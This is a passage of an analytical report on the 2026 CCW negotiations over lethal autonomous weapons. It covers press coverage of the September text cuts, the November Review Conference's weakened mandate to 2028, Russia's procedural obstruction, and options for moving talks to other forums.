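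The Post instead focused on the weakening of the text and treated the agreement as background, because it had particular deletions, an account of the closed meeting and a figure of 15 hours to report. This was a fair correction to the Dutch government's version, which gave no sign that the text had lost anything. The Post's version also made it easier to present a complicated negotiation as a story with the United States and Russia as the villains.

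### How the retellings differed

NV's English version is the fullest and adds the Post's judgement that the two countries would be "a major roadblock to progress". It does not mention that the adopted text still requires human control and judgement, or that Ukraine took part in the talks and spoke against removing whole paragraphs.

The Ukrainian-language site InternetUA was blunter, claiming in its headline that Russia and the United States are jointly sabotaging the convention on military AI. "Jointly" goes beyond the evidence, because no public source shows a common plan. "Sabotaging" is also a poor description, because either government could have blocked the report and both let it pass.

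In *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, the Russian government's official paper, Vladislav Shablovsky (2026) reported, citing the Post, that Russia and the United States had removed "fundamental restrictions" on military AI from a draft international agreement. He neither denied the story nor blamed the Americans, perhaps because his editors didn't think the cuts were embarrassing. The article then turns to UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who had said that the countries most capable in AI bear the main responsibility for it.

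Xinhua's report by 谭 discusses at length the Pentagon's directive and its similarity to the deleted provisions, which makes the American position look inconsistent. It lists the requirement for "predictable" systems among the deletions that American and Russian diplomats pushed through. It does not mention that China had asked on 2 September to delete that word, along with "explainable" and "traceable", so a Chinese reader would think that China had no part in the deletion.

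A longer version of 谭's report, on the Chinese portal ifeng, cites an unnamed analysis that the two powers want to write the world's rules for AI weapons themselves instead of leaving them to bodies such as the UN. This doesn't fit well with Russia's public statement to the preparatory committee that the CCW was the best possible platform and that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia can use its veto in the CCW to block rules it dislikes, but that is different from writing them.

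The South Korean broadcaster SBS worded its report more carefully. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, called the document a "regulation proposal", and the word "led" allows that other delegations may also have taken part.

IANS published the most useful of these retellings. It combined the Post's story with Human Rights Watch's list, so its readers learned about the design clause. It also explained what had survived, how the consensus rule works and that the recommendations were not binding. But its opening says that the two countries "forced the removal" of the safeguards. It also says Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, omitting the words "certain states, including", which showed that the original statement was about more than those two governments.

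### Errors that spread

The most common mistake is misstating what kind of document this was. InternetUA opens by saying that the two countries are seeking to remove provisions from an "international treaty", although it later says more cautiously that the document could become the first international agreement on such weapons. NV calls it a "global U.N. agreement". The Russian-language Israeli site NEWSru.co.il (2026) refers to "UN rules" in its headline but correctly calls the document a draft in its summary.

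Even Human Rights Watch, which knows the process well, wrote that the final version had narrowed "the scope of the treaty". Calling the draft a treaty is a mistake that makes the damage look greater than it was, because the sentences removed in Geneva had never bound any army.

NEWSru.co.il also made a more serious error in its headline, which said that the two countries got a requirement of human control over military AI removed. The adopted text still contains the general requirement of control and human judgement, and the Post had reported the loss of a check on targets. The site's summary says this correctly, but people who saw only the headline would believe that the group had abandoned its central principle.

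"Military AI" is too broad a term, because the definition of LAWS leaves out most of what armies do with AI. The definition also does not require a weapon to use AI. NV, IANS and InternetUA all mention the Anthropic chatbot that helped the US military identify targets in Iran. The chatbot is relevant background to American policy, but a reader could easily conclude that the deleted sentences would have governed it, even though it was only a targeting aid.

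## What the November 2026 Review Conference did with the text

The elements went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, chaired by the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. The parties had to decide whether to endorse the elements and what the expert group should do afterwards. Most of the week's argument was about the group's future work.

### Three proposals for a new mandate

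In mid-October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties negotiate a sixth protocol in 2027, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). They listed no prohibitions and wanted negotiators to build on the September elements. On 22 October, a group of 50 states, including France and Germany, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian story retold in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

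The United States submitted a working paper on 4 November, which the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarised in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The United States preferred a non-binding instrument because governments could revise it as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions on LAWS.

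A third proposal, printed as a conference document, kept the aim of a protocol but allowed an extra year.

| Proposal | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| The seven states | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Conference document | A new protocol | Draft to the parties' 2028 meeting | 15 a year |

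The American arguments are true of non-binding documents in general, but they apply equally to the September elements, which any government could already have been following for two months. Three years is also a long time to wait for the first version of a non-binding document, since the main attraction of such documents is speed. The seven states replied that negotiators should settle the open questions during the negotiations instead of holding another round of discussions first.

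### How many states wanted a treaty

Stop Killer Robots' press release *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the conference's halfway point. The Guardian put the number at more than 100, and the Swiss report that Ziegler excerpted put it at nearly 100. If all 98 states were parties to the convention, they would make up just over three quarters of its members.

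The 76 states that Human Rights Watch counted in September were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, which is a stricter test than favouring a binding instrument, so the higher number in November does not show that support had jumped. A clear majority backed the 2028 deadline early in the week, but only about a dozen states supported the one-year version, according to Løvold.

Some of this support may have been weak. France and Germany were both in the group of 50 in October, but the Guardian's report on the outcome, as Bot Mutiny retold it, lists them with the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that resisted a new law and wanted a non-binding agreement. The same report also lists European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, as supporting a new protocol or at least being willing to accept one. Perhaps France and Germany would have accepted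 negotiations but didn't want to push for them, which would fit France's behaviour in September.

### Russia blocks the agenda

On Monday Russia blocked the agenda, and the talks went off camera. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. According to 日本時事新聞, the final document also records that they could not formally review how the convention and its protocols were working, and that they dropped the opening part of the final declaration for lack of agreement. The document does not name the governments that objected.

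Russia had done something similar before. At the annual meeting in November 2024, it refused to confirm the rules of procedure without restrictions on observers, so the parties met informally, as Varella reported in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (2024). The parties avoided the problem in 2025 with a session that, according to Reaching Critical Will, skipped the general debate and lasted 31 minutes.

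A dispute over procedure costs the side that wants a decision more than the side that doesn't, because the conference had only five days. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering deliberately, and the paper itself called the tactics "uniquely obstructive". Bot Mutiny found no Russian reply in the story. The missing rules also left it unclear who could be in the room. Several countries outside the convention had to stay out of the negotiations, and on the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair about it. (Egypt signed the convention in 1981 but never ratified it.)

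### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The most detailed account of the last two days comes from Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. He reconstructs how the central sentence of the mandate changed:

| When | What the parties would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol", or an "instrument or instruments" |
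| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | An instrument |

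On Thursday the alternatives were in square brackets, which diplomats put around words that somebody has not accepted. The draft also gained a qualification that the new rules would mainly clarify or codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what Friday's "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework to which states attach protocols. The pro-treaty majority then gave up the protocol step by step. By two o'clock the text left open whether the result would bind anyone, so the remaining argument was about how to describe the work.

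Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" in the two o'clock version. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. Other delegates suspected him of using a familiar bargaining tactic, citing orders from home to avoid making concessions. The objection to "prohibitions and restrictions" is odd, because the convention's full title begins "Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons", and the elements that Russia had accepted in September contain prohibitions.

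No published account links the American delegation to a particular word on the last night. Løvold says that both countries had gradually weakened the draft by Thursday, and that the majority made concessions to win over both. The Guardian's diplomatic sources contrasted Russia with the American delegates, who they said were looking for a way to reach consensus. These accounts are compatible. The United States had objected in writing to a binding mandate, but once the text no longer committed anyone to a treaty, Russia seems to have been the one holding out.

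"Elaborate" is a weaker word than "negotiate" in this setting, but it does not exclude a treaty. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention five years later. But the cybercrime committee knew it was writing a treaty, and the parties in Geneva removed the word that would have given the expert group the same certainty.

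### The mandate to 2028

The conference formally endorsed the September elements, 日本時事新聞 reported from the version of the final document that the UN's disarmament office posted as adopted. Its official number will be CCW/CONF.VII/11. Under the new mandate, the expert group has to do the following:

- write, by consensus, an instrument "without prejudging its nature", specifying the principles and requirements of IHL that apply to LAWS and how states should implement them
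- consider whether IHL needs codifying or developing for these weapons
- recommend what legal status and form the instrument should have, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol
- report to the parties' meeting in 2028, after an interim briefing by its chair in November 2027

The group will meet for ten days a year, starting with sessions on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September 2027. The convention's small support unit will get one more full-time employee.

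The description of the endorsed elements clears up a few doubts about what happened to the draft in September. The elements still include a responsible human chain of command and limits on the type of target, duration, area and scale of an operation. People must be able to deactivate or neutralise a weapon, but only where feasible. The passages on bias in data and AI models and on automation bias also remain.

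Each mandate since 2021 has gone a little further. In 2021 the Sixth Review Conference told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022), so even the verb "elaborate", which Russia accepted in November, was five years old. The group's task became a set of elements of an instrument in 2023 and is now the instrument itself. A treaty isn't close, because the mandate advances only about one step every two or three years.

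The group also has less time than any of the three proposals would have given it. It will meet for ten days a year over two years, a total of 20 days. The seven states proposed 25 days and the slower protocol plan 30, and even the American plan allowed 30 days before its first version was due. The group needed 30 days to produce the elements, and it now has to turn them into an instrument and answer the question about legal status that it has avoided since the start.

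Russia and the United States can each block that answer twice, first when the group adopts its report and again when the parties consider it. In October, Løvold predicted that the two would push for voluntary measures, a veto and an extension with no firm deadline. He later concluded that they had got what they wanted. They did get the veto, but the instrument may still become binding and the group has a deadline. The United States had asked for a five-year mandate limited to a non-binding text, and it got neither the five years nor the limit.

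### Two readings of the same result

The officials closest to the process were the most pleased. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward" in a foreign ministry release that Ziegler reproduced. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

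Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International said the parties were "pushing the can down the road for two more years". The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity but thought the overwhelming support for negotiations had sent a strong signal.

Max Tegmark, chair of the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the risks of AI, went further. In the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he called the result "an empty agreement" and urged governments to take the subject to another assembly. "Empty" is too strong for a mandate that specifies a product and a date, but his complaint about pace is hard to rebut. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil made the same complaint more gently, saying that "diplomats are very slow."

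### Whether the September cuts helped

In den Bosch and the governments in the middle accepted the cuts in September because they wanted a text that everyone could join. The November conference gives some evidence of whether the cuts achieved this.

The comparison with 2021 supports them. That year the expert group had no agreed conclusions to send, and the Review Conference only extended the talks. In 2026 the group sent an agreed report, and the conference endorsed its contents and told the group to turn its elements into an instrument. The two conferences differ in many other ways, but it is difficult to see how the parties could have given that instruction if the group had not produced any elements.

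That argument supports having a report, but not necessarily every deletion in it. On the last night in November, Russia objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Neither objection depended on whether the elements still had a clause on predictable weapons. A delegation without instructions to accept negotiations would have refused them with either text.

The American case is less clear. The United States might have declined to endorse elements as full as those in In den Bosch's Thursday draft, which would have left less to build a mandate on. If so, the cuts achieved something, but only people who know the American delegation's instructions can say.

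Supporters of a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons must now spend part of the 20 days asking for something the July draft already contained. Before that, they may have to persuade the group that the law needs developing at all. In August, in a working paper for the last session, the ICRC had urged states to preserve the draft elements "as a baseline". In another paper, for the Review Conference, it listed the ban among the issues still to settle in a protocol and said it had wide support, according to 日本時事新聞.

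The parties that wanted to keep the language cut in September can still win it back, and any party could have reopened a fuller text in 2027 anyway. The cuts therefore lowered the starting point but did not settle the outcome. They probably made it easier for the parties to agree on something in November, but they don't seem to have brought Russia any closer to negotiations.

In both September and November, most delegations wanted a stronger text, stayed until the early hours and gave way in order to save the consensus. Løvold thought November looked like a repeat of September. These concessions may also do less visible harm by giving governments that watched them a strong reason to hold out for as long next time, unless the majority can take the negotiations to another forum.

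### The case for staying in the CCW

In den Bosch had warned in March that without agreement in Geneva, some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty, according to a Reuters report in Al-Monitor (2026). The September agreement removed the most obvious reason to do so. Whether that is a gain or a loss depends on whether the CCW is the right place for these talks.

The main argument for staying is that a treaty needs the leading military powers, as Singapore said in September. 日本時事新聞 argued that if Japan joined a treaty without those powers, it would accept limits that China, Russia and North Korea had not.

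But a CCW protocol would not bind those three against their will either, and North Korea hasn't joined the convention at all. A better argument is that governments are more likely to join rules they helped to write. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers supports this, with 111 parties that include the United States, Russia and China. But states adopted it before any army had used such lasers on a battlefield, and giving up a weapon that nobody relied on was much easier than limiting drones already flying over Ukraine.

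The CCW has produced little new law in the past 30 years. The Guardian reported that it has produced none regulating weapons in that time, but that is true only if one leaves out the 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, which is mostly about clearing them up afterwards.

Contact between the United States and China might also make the talks more productive. During the week of the conference, the United States said that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. If the two countries agreed on wording, the CCW would be a convenient place to adopt it, provided Russia did not block it.

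### What happened with mines and cluster munitions

Critics of the CCW usually point to two treaties that each began with a disappointing CCW conference. In October 1996, five months after the CCW's parties had stopped short of banning anti-personnel mines, Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a ban. In December 1997, 122 states did so.

Ten years later the same thing happened with cluster munitions, which scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these don't explode when they land, and they kill civilians later. In November 2006 the CCW's Third Review Conference could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo in February 2007, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin 15 months later, in May 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on that treaty, told the Guardian that a treaty can be negotiated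 in 15 months.

The negotiations could move quickly because nobody had to wait for the most reluctant government. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Both treaties still affected some outsiders, at least for a time. In 2016 the American company Textron stopped making cluster munitions, citing lower orders and the political climate. But the United States supplied cluster munitions to Ukraine from 2023, and Russia had used its own there since the start of the invasion. Lithuania left the cluster-munition treaty in 2025. The remaining members still meet, most recently in Laos, according to *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026).

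Supporters of leaving the CCW tend to omit that it kept working on a weaker protocol on cluster munitions after 2008, with strong American support. The protocol would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, including large numbers in countries outside the Dublin treaty. In 2011 about fifty governments refused to accept it because they feared it would legitimise newer munitions, and the proposal failed. States that leave for a stronger treaty may therefore block a weaker rule that the large powers would have accepted.

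Autonomous weapons are also harder to stigmatise than cluster bombs. A dud from a cluster bomb can lie in a field for years, where anyone who finds it can photograph it. An autonomous drone may differ from a remotely piloted one only in a software setting, and it destroys itself on impact. A ban among willing states would still govern what they buy and build, but outsiders could seldom prove that an army had broken it.

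### The General Assembly and other ways round a veto

A treaty negotiated through the General Assembly would be something in between. All UN members take part there, and a majority can adopt a text. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at its negotiating conference, and a few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. Russia abstained and has never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify. China also abstained but joined in 2020, which is some evidence that a country can later accept a treaty it didn't vote for.

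The Assembly has so far used its majority to press the CCW to act rather than to replace it. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a draft resolution calling on the convention's parties to move to negotiations on LAWS. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞. Three weeks later the parties failed to move to negotiations. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's drafts in December, but even a large majority there cannot change the CCW's rules.

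On 24 November the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, raised the subject at the UN Security Council, in a debate on conflict resolution and technological change. She argued that no weapon or technology should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (the ICRC's title for the speech). The Council can draw attention to the problem but is unlikely to write the rules, since the United States and Russia have a veto there too.

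Under Article 8 of the convention, a less familiar option, a majority of the parties can have the UN convene a conference on a new protocol, open to all states. A majority is 65 parties, and 70 had said by September that they were ready to negotiate. Russia could not prevent the conference from meeting, and Egypt could attend. But states must adopt a new protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, which they adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents would claim the right to veto the final text.

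An Article 8 conference would at least make it harder for one delegation to spend the first day blocking the agenda. If Russia then refused the finished protocol, the protocol's supporters would have a complete treaty text to take to the General Assembly, as happened with the Arms Trade Treaty. That seems better than leaving with only the September elements, which many of them consider incomplete.

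They also don't have to choose immediately. The same diplomats can attend the expert group in March and August 2027 while preparing a conference elsewhere, although small delegations would struggle to staff both. The parties meet again on 10–12 November 2027, when the chair reports on progress. By then the group will have used 10 of its 20 days, and it should be fairly clear whether Russia's delegation has received new instructions.
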